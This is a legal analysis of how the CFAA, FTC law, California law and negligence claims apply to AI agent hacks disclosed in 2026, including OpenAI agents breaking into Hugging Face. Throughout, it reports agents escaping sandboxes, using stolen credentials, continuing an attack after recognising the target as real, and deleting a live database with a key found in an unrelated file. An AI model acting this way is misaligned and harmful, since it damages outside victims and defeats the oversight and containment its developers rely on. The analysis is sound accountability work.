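Convictions look unlikely for the hacks disclosed in 2026, because the CFAA mainly punishes people who mean to enter a computer without permission, and there is no public evidence that anybody at OpenAI or Anthropic meant their agents to do so. Convictions would be much easier to get if employees had watched a hack and let it continue. The agents' acts do look criminal at first sight. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate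 subcommittee on September 30 that the published accounts of the Hugging Face attack "would read like a criminal indictment" if "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee". The office of Rep. Lieu, a California Democrat, said the same acts would be a felony if a human had committed them.

### Access and authorization

The CFAA's most general offense, section 1030(a)(2), applies to anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorization, or exceeds their authorization, and obtains information from it. The law covers nearly every computer connected to the internet, including many outside the United States. A first offense usually carries up to a year in prison, or up to five if, for example, the defendant acted for commercial advantage.

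The attack on Hugging Face clearly involved access and information, since the agents ran commands on the company's machines and downloaded private code. OpenAI had started the agents and was running them for its own test, so prosecutors could at least argue that their access counted as OpenAI's.

The leading decision on authorization is *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, took money to look up a license plate in a police database. He had a valid login, but his department allowed him to use the database only for police work. The Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that he had not broken the CFAA, because he was entitled to see the information, whatever his reason for looking. Justice Amy Coney Barrett described a "gates-up-or-down" test, under which a person either may or may not enter a system or a particular part of it.

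The agents used other people's credentials to get into parts of Hugging Face that were closed to them. RubyGems is a harder case because anyone could open an account and publish a package there, as the agents did. They may have broken the registry's rules, but the Court left open whether a written rule can put a system off limits or whether that takes a technical barrier, such as a login. The attempt to steal users' access keys would be a better basis for a charge, because the CFAA also punishes attempts.

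The same question arises with government websites. At the September hearing, Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, listed recent attacks on the Commerce and Education departments and the SEC, according to *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026). The CFAA gives federal computers extra protection, but much of the data on such sites is public, and visitors need no permission to read it.

### The state of mind for each offense

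The CFAA defines a "person" to include individuals, companies, governments and other legal entities, but not software, so an AI model cannot be a defendant. Prosecutors need to prove that a person or company had a guilty state of mind. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote in its reasoning that its target was real and then continued the attack. Such a record would help convict a human hacker, but the model's reasoning does not prove what anyone at Anthropic intended.

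The main offenses differ in what that state of mind must be.

| Offense | State of mind | Required result | Main obstacle in an agent hack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obtaining information, (a)(2) | Intentional access without authorization | The defendant obtains information | Nobody at the developer intended the access |
| Computer fraud, (a)(4) | Knowing access, with intent to defraud | The access furthers the fraud and yields something of value | Nobody planned a fraud |
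| Intentional damage, (a)(5)(A) | Knowingly causing the transmission of a program, code or command, and intending damage | Damage | Nobody intended damage |
| Reckless damage, (a)(5)(B) | Intentional access without authorization, and recklessness about damage | Damage | Nobody at the developer intended the access |
| Resulting damage, (a)(5)(C) | Intentional access without authorization; no particular state of mind about damage | Damage and financial loss | Nobody at the developer intended the access |

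Recklessness means knowing about a serious risk and taking it anyway without good reason. Ballard Spahr lawyers Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) argue in *AI Gone Rogue* that a company could face charges under (a)(5)(B) if it deliberately switched off a model's safeguards while leaving it connected to outside networks. OpenAI's test fits that description fairly well.

The argument has a serious weakness, however, because (a)(5)(B) requires the access to be intentional and applies recklessness only to the damage. A company that took the risk that its agent would enter other people's networks was reckless about the access, and the CFAA has no offense of reckless access.

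A 1984 version of the law punished people who "knowingly" accessed a computer without authorization. In 1986 Congress deliberately chose a stricter word for (a)(2), "intentionally", partly to protect people who stumbled into someone else's files. An AI lab whose agent escapes can rely on the same requirement, although its situation is very different from theirs.

Damage may also be hard to prove. The CFAA defines it as harm to the integrity or availability of data, programs or systems. Most courts do not count copying alone, and copying is most of what the agents did. Prosecutors would have a better case over the private repository that agents edited at Hugging Face, or the malicious package from Claude that ran on 15 systems.

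Justice Department policy also requires prosecutors to be ready to prove that the defendant knew, at the time, the facts that made the access unauthorized. OpenAI did not know that its agents were inside Hugging Face until after the attack. KQED, a San Francisco public broadcaster, said that the models "were told to hack" but not to break into another company's servers. Leonard Bailey, who used to lead a cybersecurity unit at the department, told Johnson that he "would not be looking at a CFAA charge as the statute exists today".

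### Linking the agent's acts to the company

A company has no mind of its own either, yet American courts convict companies of crimes that require intent. Since *New York Central v. United States*, a 1909 Supreme Court case about a railroad, a company can be guilty of a crime that an employee commits on the job, at least partly for the company's benefit. The rule depends on a human employee's guilt, and an agent has none. Ohm's comparison shows why extending the rule to agent hacks is still tempting, since OpenAI's agents were doing work that OpenAI had given them. But this could be very harsh. A company may be guilty even when it had forbidden the employee's act, so a lab that had taken every sensible precaution could be convicted because of one strange run.

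Others treat the agent as a tool. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said in September that "if someone tells a tool to do something, and the tool does it", people do not ask what to do about the tool. His remark, reported in Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC*, was mainly about consumer protection. The cybersecurity attorney Ilia Kolochenko similarly argued in July that existing law puts responsibility on whoever deployed the agent (reported in Rutherford, 2026).

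There is some precedent for this. In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a self-copying program that spread across the early internet and crashed many computers. He had not meant to cause the damage, but an appeals court upheld his CFAA conviction in 1991. Cohen and colleagues cite this case and a 2021 ruling that let a car owner sue Porsche under the CFAA over a remote software update that went wrong.

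Neither case settles the question, because Morris wanted his program to enter other people's computers and Porsche meant to send its update to the cars, though neither planned the damage that followed. In an agent hack, nobody planned the entry. Ferguson's remark does not cover unplanned entry, since OpenAI told its agents to attack practice targets and they attacked Hugging Face.

Prosecutors could also combine what different employees knew. One engineer at a lab may know that agents have reached the internet, another that they have used stolen passwords, and a manager that the next test starts tomorrow. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), an appeals court let a jury add up employees' knowledge and attribute the total to the bank. This approach could help in a case against OpenAI, where different staff saw different warning signs. But combining employees' knowledge does not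 establish intent if none of them had it. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. rejected the approach in a 2010 civil fraud case, partly because it could make a company liable when no employee had known enough to be at fault.

Repeated incidents give prosecutors their best argument. Elimu Kajunju, an attorney at Rimon Law, told Johnson that only the first company to suffer such an incident could claim it had not known what its agents might do. After "a second or third or fourth", he said, "we can't say that anymore". In an Associated Press report, *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (Tucker, 2026), Jack Nelson, a lawyer and security chief at the software company Ivanti, compared the developers to a tiger owner who leaves the cage unlocked.

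The evidence of earlier trouble at OpenAI may be extensive. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, a civil suit filed in November, alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and that it "ignored or missed" signs of escape before the Hugging Face attack. Staff who missed a sign were at most careless, but staff who ignored one they understood may have been reckless.

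Even recklessness would not be enough, though. A trucking company knows its drivers will have some accidents this year, but it does not intentionally cause them. Courts do treat people as knowing a fact if they strongly suspected it and deliberately avoided finding out. That rule might cover a lab that switched off its monitoring to avoid seeing break-ins, but probably not a lab with poor monitoring.

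### One hack in three versions

Suppose a lab is testing how well an agent finds flaws in practice software. The agent escapes its sandbox, finds a password online, logs in to a hospital supplier's server and copies the customer list.

If nothing like this had happened before, and the staff had checked the sandbox and believed it was sealed, the lab has almost certainly not broken the CFAA, because nobody intended the access or knowingly took a serious risk. The earliest of Anthropic's cases is closest to this scenario, although a proper check would have revealed the open connection.

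Now suppose another agent had escaped a month earlier and logged in to a stranger's account. The lab's head of security warned in writing that it would happen again. Managers fixed one flaw and restarted the test because they had a release date to meet. They were reckless, but they hoped the agent would stay inside, so it is hard to say they intended it to escape.

The prosecution's best argument would be that the managers could foresee that at least one break-in was almost certain. If the warning had estimated one break-in per 1,000 runs and the managers then started 10,000 runs, they could expect about ten break-ins. Criminal law often treats near-certainty about a result as knowledge of it, but no court has decided whether near-certainty would also make an AI agent's access intentional.

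The Hugging Face attack resembles this second version, except that OpenAI had a less specific warning. OpenAI had seen its agents escape before, but its published account does not show that anyone expected them to break into another company.

Finally, suppose an engineer sees the agent inside the supplier's server and leaves it running overnight to find out how far it can get. The engineer could have stopped the agent but chose to let it take more data. Prosecutors could charge the engineer, and also the company, because the engineer was at work and acting partly for its benefit. The defense might argue that the engineer only failed to act, which is usually a crime only if the law imposes a duty to act. That argument is weak when the lab is still running the agent and could shut it down.

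A slow response would be different, because an engineer who spends two hours trying to understand an alert has not decided to let a hack continue. In June, OpenAI's on-call staff advised that a run did not need to stop after an alert, but the alert concerned OpenAI's own server. The company has not disclosed any case in which its staff watched agents inside someone else's system and let them continue.

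### Private suits under section 1030(g)

Victims can sue under Section 1030(g) for compensation or a court order without waiting for prosecutors, and they need only show that their claims are more likely true than not. But they must still prove that the defendant violated the CFAA, so they face the same problem with intent. Cohen and colleagues think victims could potentially sue on the basis of recklessness or foreseeability, but such a suit would succeed only if the court also found intentional access.

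The victim must also show one of five kinds of harm. A business would usually rely on losses of at least $5,000 within a year. The cost of investigating and repairing a break-in counts, so Hugging Face would probably pass this threshold easily. An organization that learned of a hack months later and only changed a password might not reach it.

A victim who relies on the $5,000 threshold can recover only economic damages. In *Van Buren*, the Supreme Court linked "loss" to technological harm, such as corrupted files, so a company may recover nothing for the value of a copied secret. The victim must sue within two years of the hack or of discovering the damage.

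Since 2001, section 1030(g) has also barred suits over "the negligent design or manufacture of computer hardware, computer software, or firmware". After an agent hack, a victim would most naturally complain that the lab trained its model carelessly or built an insecure sandbox, and a court could well call either one negligent software design. The victim could instead sue over how the lab ran the test, such as a decision to restart it after an alert. That might avoid the bar, but a careless restart is still not intentional access. The bar applies only to suits under the CFAA, so it does not block negligence claims under state law.

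The private group Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI under California's hacking law on September 29, in a California court, over the Hugging Face attack. The group seeks an order forbidding OpenAI and its agents to enter other people's systems without permission, but no money, according to *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026). OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit". California's law may be easier to use than the CFAA because its main offenses require "knowing" rather than "intentional" access, and Kajunju's argument about repeated incidents is better suited to showing knowledge than intent.

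### Investigations and charges by December 2026

By early December, no federal criminal charge against an AI developer over an agent hack was publicly known. Tucker reported that the FBI had not announced an investigation by September 24, and Mills (2026) wrote in *AI Agents Hacking Escapes CFAA Charges Due to 1986 Law* on October 13 that there were still no criminal charges. On December 2, Republicans in Congress were complaining that the federal government was not enforcing existing laws, while House Democrats wanted new rules, according to *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation* (Johnson, 2026).

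Senior officials have given little sign that anyone will be charged. In September, FBI Director Kash Patel told Hawley that the bureau should pursue people who create rogue models "with the intention to commit a criminal act". None of the known lab incidents would meet that test. Attorney General Todd Blanche made a broader promise to investigate "if anyone associated with AI violates criminal law", but that leaves open whether anyone has.

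Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on June 2, directs the Attorney General to prioritize CFAA cases against anyone who "utilizes AI to illegally access or damage a computer". The order affects prosecutors' priorities, but a president cannot change the elements of a crime. Its wording also fits a criminal who uses an AI tool much better than a lab that has lost control of one.

Former prosecutors disagree about the prospects of prosecuting a developer. Michael Zweiback, who led the cybercrime section of the US Attorney's office in Los Angeles, told Tucker that the Justice Department has laws it could use against a company that was "reckless in the way that it tests its AI agents". He thought prosecutors would have to decide whether to make an example of a company. Kiran Raj, a former senior Justice Department official, said it would be "a pretty big stretch" to claim that the companies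 were trying to hack anyone. Raj's view fits the CFAA's wording better, unless investigators find a case like that of the engineer who left the agent running.

A conviction might not cost a large company much directly. The usual maximum fine for a company that commits a federal felony is $500,000, or twice the gain or loss from the crime if that is higher. The company could lose much more money through damage to its reputation and its chances of winning government contracts. Executives would face prison only if prosecutors proved their personal guilt, which is harder than proving the company's.

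State officials have moved faster, mostly using civil powers. The Alabama Attorney General (2026) announced a subpoena to OpenAI on August 24, after a group of states demanded information about the attack. Iowa Attorney General Brenna Bird said the company had "badly managed a security test".

California went furthest by suing OpenAI, but its complaint relies on unfair competition and nuisance law. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the state also accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas with little more than public information and redacted messages. No court has tested these allegations. If the suit forces OpenAI to hand over internal messages, they could show who knew what before each hack, and federal prosecutors would need the same evidence.

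### Proposals to amend the law

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, fears that an agent could do something criminal by human standards and leave nobody legally responsible, Stanciuc reported. Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, want to close that gap with the AI Agent Accountability Act, which would amend the CFAA. Hawley's office announced it on October 1 in a release carried by Targeted News Service. Graham (2026) wrote in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* that the senators had introduced the bill, while LaCasse wrote in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* only that they planned to.

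The bill would create criminal and civil liability. According to 葉, an operator would be liable for knowingly letting an agent recklessly cause damage or loss through hacking. A developer would be liable if it knew or should have known that its agent could hack and failed to take reasonable measures to prevent it. The US Attorney General and state attorneys general could bring cases. Murphy said executives might go to jail.

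This would probably cover the second version of the hypothetical, since managers who restarted a test after a written warning would struggle to argue that their precautions were reasonable. It might also cover the first. Every frontier lab knows that its best models can hack, so the outcome would depend almost entirely on what a jury considers reasonable.

"Should have known" is also a low standard for a crime. It describes negligence, which federal criminal law seldom punishes with prison. Before the announcement, Hawley had spoken of liability for "reckless" design, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). A recklessness standard would be easier to defend because it would exclude developers whose only fault was not foreseeing a new kind of failure.

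Ohm has suggested amending the CFAA so that victims can sue developers and deployers when an agent carries out a cyberattack. Section 1030(g) already allows private suits, so the change would help mainly if victims no longer had to prove that the company intended the access. Civil liability would avoid the harshest objection to the Hawley–Murphy bill, which is that people could go to prison for a mistake.

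Bailey doubted that rewriting the CFAA for AI would help, because laws of this kind are supposed to be "technology neutral". Congress could address that objection by punishing anyone who recklessly releases software that breaks into other people's computers, whether or not the software uses AI. But this law could also apply to security researchers who write hacking tools to test defenses, so it would need a careful exception for them.

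Passing a new law may be harder than drafting one. At the September hearing, Republican senators Rick Scott and Joni Ernst stressed the need to stay ahead of China. Ferguson said the same month that it was too early for new laws.

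## Consumer protection law and private lawsuits

A regulator or a victim can hold an AI developer liable for an agent hack without proving that anybody intended it. Most civil claims depend on whether the company was careless or misled people, and the public evidence of carelessness is much stronger than the evidence of criminal intent. But the FTC can collect little money for a first violation, and private victims often suffer a kind of loss that courts refuse to compensate.

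### Ferguson on Rytr and on "rogue" AI

FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, one of the Force's leaders, discussed agent hacks at a Reuters event on September 25, 2026. *The FTC Chairman Issues a Warning to AI Companies About ‘Rogue’ AI* (Bolt, 2026) summarized his remarks as a warning that the human operators, not the tools, are accountable. According to *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem* (Zweifel-Keegan), Ferguson also objected to companies talking about agents as if they were people, which he saw as an attempt to avoid liability. He thought Congress should consider new laws only if existing ones proved insufficient, and should not take advice from market leaders alone.

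Two years earlier, Ferguson had opposed holding an AI company responsible for what its product might do. In 2024 the FTC, then under Lina Khan, settled a case against Rytr, which sold a writing tool that could produce fake customer reviews. Ferguson dissented, joined by Commissioner Melissa Holyoak. He argued that the FTC had to prove a substantial injury that people could not avoid, and that punishing the maker of a general-purpose tool because others might use it to deceive would discourage innovation. The FTC canceled the Rytr order in 2025, when Ferguson was chairman.

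The two positions are compatible for hacks that happen in a lab's own tests. A Rytr customer would have had to decide to post a fake review, whereas OpenAI itself was running the agents that attacked Hugging Face and took real credentials and code. The positions are harder to reconcile when a customer is using the agent. If that agent broke into a stranger's server, the developer could quote Ferguson's dissent in its defense.

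### Is an agent hack an unfair practice?

Capelouto and Gold (2026) reported on September 30, in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR*, that the FTC had begun investigating the three organizations earlier that year. On October 14 the agency sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, a form of subpoena. In the demands, each more than 50 pages long, it requested records of security incidents and safeguards, marketing materials, and documents on privacy policies, according to Curi (2026), in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*. The FTC also planned to make top executives testify and to send demands to outside AI organizations later. METR may have useful records, but the FTC has little power to punish a genuine nonprofit.

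The security records could help show that a company acted unfairly. Under Section 5, a practice is unfair only if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers that they could not reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition.

**Substantial injury.** Hugging Face is a business, so the FTC would probably focus on its users, including the 14 whose credentials the agents found and those whose datasets they reached. A small harm can count as substantial if it affects many people, but not if it is speculative. If most users only had to change a password, injury would be the weakest part of the case. The FTC could respond that the stolen credentials made further harm likely, but OpenAI would point out that its agents were looking for test answers rather than bank details.

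Hugging Face's users could not reasonably have avoided the harm, because they had no say in how OpenAI ran its tests and no way of knowing about them. The exception is a user who had published a password, who could have avoided part of it. The FTC also has a useful precedent from 2015, when an appeals court let it pursue the hotel company Wyndham for weak security that had allowed criminals to steal guests' card details. OpenAI's connection to the harm is more direct than Wyndham's, since OpenAI's own software carried out the theft.

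**Benefits.** The public gains from knowing how well a model can hack, as OpenAI could argue, but the test could have provided the same benefit in a better sandbox. The fair comparison is between restarting on July 7 and restarting later with stronger containment, and a delay of a few weeks seems minor.

The FTC would still have to write an order that a court could enforce. In 2018 an appeals court threw out the agency's order against LabMD, a medical laboratory, because it required reasonable security without specifying what that meant. An order against an AI lab would therefore need to require specific precautions, such as cutting off internet access during hacking tests.

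The marketing materials could support a claim of deception, which does not require proof of injury. The FTC would need to show that a company's statements were likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that mattered to them. A lab that advertised isolated testing while its staff knew that agents were reaching the internet would be vulnerable to such a claim if customers cared about the isolation. A bank choosing an AI supplier might well care, but many people who use a chatbot for recipes probably never think about how the company tests its models.

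Ferguson also said that "audit trails tell the real story". Zweifel-Keegan reads this as creating a de facto federal standard, under which companies need permanent records of who authorized a task, what the agent was allowed to do and which limits applied. Keeping such records is sensible for any company that expects an investigation, but a chairman's conference remark is not a rule, and an incomplete log would not by itself violate Section 5.

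### What the FTC can collect

The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first violation of Section 5. It usually obtains an order requiring the company to change its behavior, and can seek penalties of more than $50,000 per violation if the company disobeys. Facebook settled an FTC privacy case in 2012 without paying anything, then paid $5 billion in 2019 for violating the resulting order.

For decades the FTC also got money back for consumers by asking federal courts to order payment along with an injunction. The Supreme Court ended that practice in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021). A lower court had ordered the payday lender Scott Tucker and his companies to pay about $1.27 billion for misleading borrowers. The justices ruled unanimously that Section 13(b) of the FTC Act, which the agency had used, allows injunctions but not payments of this kind.

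Section 19 of the same law still allows refunds and damages, but the process is slower. Unless the company broke a specific FTC rule, the agency must first win a case in its own administrative system. It must then persuade a court that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. Building a sandbox badly is careless rather than dishonest, so the FTC would probably need to show that the company had lied about its safeguards.

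A first FTC case over an agent hack would most likely produce an order about testing, and the company would risk penalties if it failed again. The order could protect future victims, but Hugging Face and its users would receive nothing unless the company agreed to pay in a settlement, as companies sometimes do.

### Faster penalties from the states

State attorneys general have more freedom to seek money. In its lawsuit over the agent hacks, which Johnson reported on November 16, California asks for civil penalties as well as court orders. The state's unfair competition law allows up to $2,500 for each violation, including the first.

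The total depends heavily on how a court counts violations. If it counted one violation for each of the 80 times OpenAI allegedly lost control of its agents, the maximum would be $200,000, a negligible sum for the company. If it counted one for each Californian who relied on a misleading safety claim, the total could reach billions of dollars.

The California Attorney General's complaint makes both kinds of argument. It alleges that the Hugging Face attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous. It also alleges that OpenAI misled customers and the public with assurances about monitoring and secure sandboxes, and failed to follow its own internal policies.

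California's other claim is public nuisance, an old area of law used against problems such as polluted rivers and blocked roads. The state argues that people who use connected computers should not have to pay to protect themselves from a company's unsafe experiments. California courts have applied nuisance law broadly before, making former paint manufacturers pay to remove lead paint from homes. The claim against OpenAI is closer to the law's traditional use because it concerns the company's own activity rather than a product sold long ago. But the state will have to show a continuing danger, and OpenAI will say that it has since improved its sandboxes.

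A separate group of state attorneys general sued OpenAI on October 14, alleging that it had misled users, including children, about the safety of its chatbot. Curi describes the suit as a consumer protection case rather than a hacking case. It could still affect the hacking cases if a court decides how specific a safety claim must be before a company can be liable for it.

### Negligence

A business that suffers an agent hack can bring its own lawsuit. The most obvious claim is negligence, which requires the business to prove that the developer owed it a duty of care, breached that duty, and thereby caused a kind of damage that the law compensates.

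A lab might deny owing any duty to a company it had never heard of. That defense looks weak when the lab's own conduct created the danger, since a sandbox is meant to protect strangers' computers.

Breach depends on what a reasonable lab would have done. In a 1947 case about a runaway barge, Judge Learned Hand wrote that a company is careless if *B* < *P* × *L*, where *B* is the cost of a precaution, *P* the probability of harm without it, and *L* the size of the loss. Suppose it would cost a lab $400,000 to delay a test and repair the sandbox, and an escape would cause $20 million of harm. If the chance of an escape is 5 percent, the expected loss is $1 million, and the lab should delay the test and make the repair. If the chance is 1 percent, the expected loss is $200,000, and the lab could reasonably go ahead.

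The formula shows why earlier warnings matter so much in a negligence case, even though nobody can calculate *P* so precisely for an AI agent and juries do not usually work from a formula. After agents had reached the internet and taken over a server, OpenAI could not reasonably have treated another escape as a remote possibility. *Bring On the AI Lawsuits* (Uren, 2026) describes the recent hacks as closer to foreseeable failures that reasonable controls would have prevented.

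Other labs had similar incidents. Uren cites a Wall Street Journal report that Google's Gemini hacked three companies during a test in May, and notes that Meta has disclosed incidents too. OpenAI could argue that it was no more careless than its competitors, but courts do not have to accept an industry's common practice as reasonable. In a 1932 case, a court held tugboat owners liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, although few tugs carried them at the time.

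Causation is fairly simple when an agent escapes from a lab's own test, because no criminal comes between the developer and the victim. It is more complicated when a customer deliberately uses an agent to attack somebody. The Institute for Law & AI, a legal research organization, warns that courts may treat the attacker's act as breaking the chain of responsibility, which would leave the victim to sue a small, hostile group with little money.

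The last element, damage, may be the greatest obstacle. Under negligence law, plaintiffs can recover compensation for injuries to people and property, but often not for purely financial loss. After a gas leak near Los Angeles drove thousands of residents from their homes, local businesses sued for the income they had lost. The California Supreme Court ruled against them in 2019, partly because a single accident can cause financial losses to an almost unlimited number of people.

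There are exceptions, such as when a contractor's work is meant to benefit a particular business. A company that an agent targeted more or less by accident would not normally qualify. If the agent deleted the company's files, the company could argue that it had suffered property damage, but courts disagree about whether data is property. The argument is weaker still if the agent only copied the files.

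### Is an AI model a product?

Clayton spoke of companies being responsible for their "products", a word that can matter legally. Under product liability law, a buyer or bystander injured by a defective product can sometimes recover damages without proving that the manufacturer was careless.

Courts developed these rules for physical goods and have often treated software as a service or as information instead, but that is beginning to change. In 2025, a federal judge in Florida let a product liability claim against the chatbot company Character.AI proceed in a case brought by the mother of a teenager who died by suicide, a decision discussed in UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product*. The judge ruled early in the case and did not decide whether the company was liable. In December 2025, the Drug & Device Law Blog (2025) noted that no court had yet decided liability in the chatbot cases.

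A victim of an agent hack would face further problems under product liability law, which usually applies to things a company distributes commercially. The model most responsible for the Hugging Face attack was never on sale. For a hack by a public model, the victim would probably have to show that the design was defective, which often means identifying a safer one that the developer could have used. The two sides would then repeat much of the argument about reasonable care. UIC Law Library adds that some AI systems change after release, which makes it hard to say which version was defective. The limit on purely financial loss also applies to product claims.

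### Contracts and the PocketOS deletion

Customers have usually accepted the developer's terms, which can limit what they recover in a lawsuit. Business contracts for AI services commonly cap the developer's liability at about what the customer paid over the previous year, and may also require the customer to cover claims arising from its use of the service.

The case of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses, shows how much a customer could lose. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that PocketOS was using a programming agent from the software company Cursor, and that the agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The agent was working in a test environment when it hit a problem with a credential. It found a key for PocketOS's cloud provider in an unrelated file and used it to delete the storage volume that held the live database.

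PocketOS could blame Cursor for the agent's permissions, Anthropic for the model's judgment, or the cloud provider for letting one key delete so much. Each of those companies could blame PocketOS for leaving the key in the file. If a customer pays a supplier $200 a month under a contract that caps liability at a year's fees, it could recover at most $2,400 from that supplier, even if the lost data was worth far more.

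An outsider has not signed the contract, so the cap does not bind it. The contract may still determine who finally pays. A hacked retailer might win damages from an AI developer, which could then demand the money from the small business that was using the agent.

Contracts can also expose a developer to claims. OpenAI was a Hugging Face customer when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and website terms almost always forbid customers to enter private systems. Hugging Face might therefore have a claim for breach of contract. Such a claim can cover financial loss that negligence law would exclude, although Hugging Face's own terms may limit the amount.

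Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that few precedents exist on how to divide blame between developers and users. Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, told her it was unsettled whether AI companies must secure their models against contributing to harm and whether users share responsibility for the instructions they give.

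### One victim's claim

In the earlier example, an escaped agent copied a hospital supplier's customer list. Suppose the supplier is in California and spends $80,000 on investigators and repairs. A hospital then cancels a contract that would have earned the supplier $300,000, bringing the supplier's total loss to $380,000.

The supplier first has to learn that an AI agent was responsible. If the lab does not tell the supplier, there will probably be no lawsuit.

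If the lab does tell the supplier and the supplier sues for negligence, the supplier's lawyers will need the lab's internal messages to prove that managers ignored a warning. A court can order the lab to produce them, but even California's attorney general has complained about OpenAI's answers to subpoenas, and a small company may not be able to afford a long lawsuit.

The messages are damning, and the jury finds the lab careless. But the agent got in with a password that the supplier's technician had posted online, so the jury assigns the supplier 25 percent of the fault. The judge allows the $80,000 as the cost of repairing damage to the supplier's system but rejects the $300,000 because it is purely financial loss. The supplier wins 75 percent of $80,000, or $60,000. Each side normally pays its own lawyers in an American negligence case, and the supplier's legal bill could easily exceed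 $60,000.

A stricter judge might also reject the $80,000, because the agent had only copied data. A lab that wanted to avoid publicity might instead offer the full $380,000 in a confidential settlement. That would be good for the supplier, but the next victim would learn nothing from it.

The supplier might have a stronger claim under California's computer crime law. It lets the owner of a computer recover the cost of checking whether an intruder altered anything, and a judge can also award legal fees. But the supplier would have to prove that the lab acted knowingly, which is harder than proving carelessness.

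#### The first test in court

The nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology is suing OpenAI under that law over the Hugging Face attack. *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) quotes the group as saying that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents". The group alleges that OpenAI knew hundreds of agents were running amok, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*.

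It also cites a newer state law, Civil Code section 1714.46, in force since January 1, 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) explains that this section bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI from arguing that it "autonomously caused the harm". OpenAI therefore cannot escape liability in California just by saying its agents acted on their own.

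The section removes one defense, but the group must still prove the rest of its case, including that OpenAI acted knowingly. A developer can still argue that it could not have foreseen the harm or that somebody else was partly at fault. The group may also have trouble establishing standing, because California's computer crime law gives the right to sue to the computer owner who suffers a loss, in this case Hugging Face. OpenAI may be able to get the suit dismissed without a ruling on whether it was responsible.

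### The argument over a liability shield

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has been the administration's most forceful advocate of liability for AI labs. He told a House committee on September 15 that labs should not get exemptions. On CNBC six days later, he imagined a lab warning of a 10 percent chance of extinction and then asking the government to assume the liability. "And we will not do that," he said (Pringle, 2026, *Government will not be 'liability shield' for AI labs amid safety standoff*). He called the Hugging Face attack the "responsibility of the OpenAI management" and said the labs could slow down whenever they wanted.

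The best-documented request from a lab was for an antitrust exemption. *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for competitors to be allowed to coordinate a slower pace of development. Rivals who agreed to delay their products might break antitrust law, which bans many agreements between competitors. An exemption would protect them from that charge, but would not stop Hugging Face from suing OpenAI over a break-in.

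Bessent treated antitrust waivers and liability shields as much the same thing. According to Uren's summary, he argued that either would mean labs were not liable for what they build. That is misleading, because the antitrust request concerned coordination rather than injuries. Bessent was more convincing when he said that each lab can slow down by itself, though a lab that does so alone may lose customers to a less careful rival.

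The companies say they want more government involvement in safety. In his September essay, Amodei suggested that the government help coordinate safety standards and make them legally binding. OpenAI's Sam Altman told Fortune that it would be "insane" not to have governments put guardrails around the technology. Binding standards could restrict the labs quite severely, so it is unfair to treat these proposals as merely a request for protection.

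Critics reply that the labs want to choose their own rules. Ferguson, giving his personal opinion, said "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek both regulation and an antitrust exemption. The law professor Zephyr Teachout argued in The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026) that the companies had asked for immunity from laws against collusion, an AI-only regulator, and federal preemption of state laws.

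Preemption, in which federal law overrides state law, would be the most valuable of these protections in an agent hack. Negligence, California's bar on the autonomy defense and the state's case against OpenAI all come from state law, so a broad federal statute could remove much of the law a victim can now use, even without mentioning a liability shield. A narrower statute might override only state rules on how companies develop AI and still allow ordinary lawsuits.

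A federal policy framework described by The Fulcrum would set one national AI standard but let states keep enforcing laws that protect children, consumers and public safety. It also says developers should not be responsible when a third party misuses their tools. That would help a developer whose customer ordered an attack, but it would do little for OpenAI in the Hugging Face case, because OpenAI was using the tool itself.

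### Khan's case for existing law

Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC until January 2025, agrees with Bessent that AI companies should be liable, but wants the government to act more aggressively. She has called on officials to use existing laws against dangerous AI products (Common Dreams, *AI Firms Can and Must Face Liability for 'Dangerous, Unvetted Products'*, 2026). She also argues that prosecutors do not need new laws to go after the companies' chief executives (Wright, *A Reminder From Lina Khan*, 2026).

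One of her examples is a 1934 Supreme Court decision about companies in a "race to the bottom". This description fits *FTC v. R. F. Keppel & Bro.*, which concerned candy packaged as a lottery to appeal to children. Manufacturers who disliked the practice felt pressure to copy it or lose sales, and the Court allowed the FTC to stop it as an unfair method of competition.

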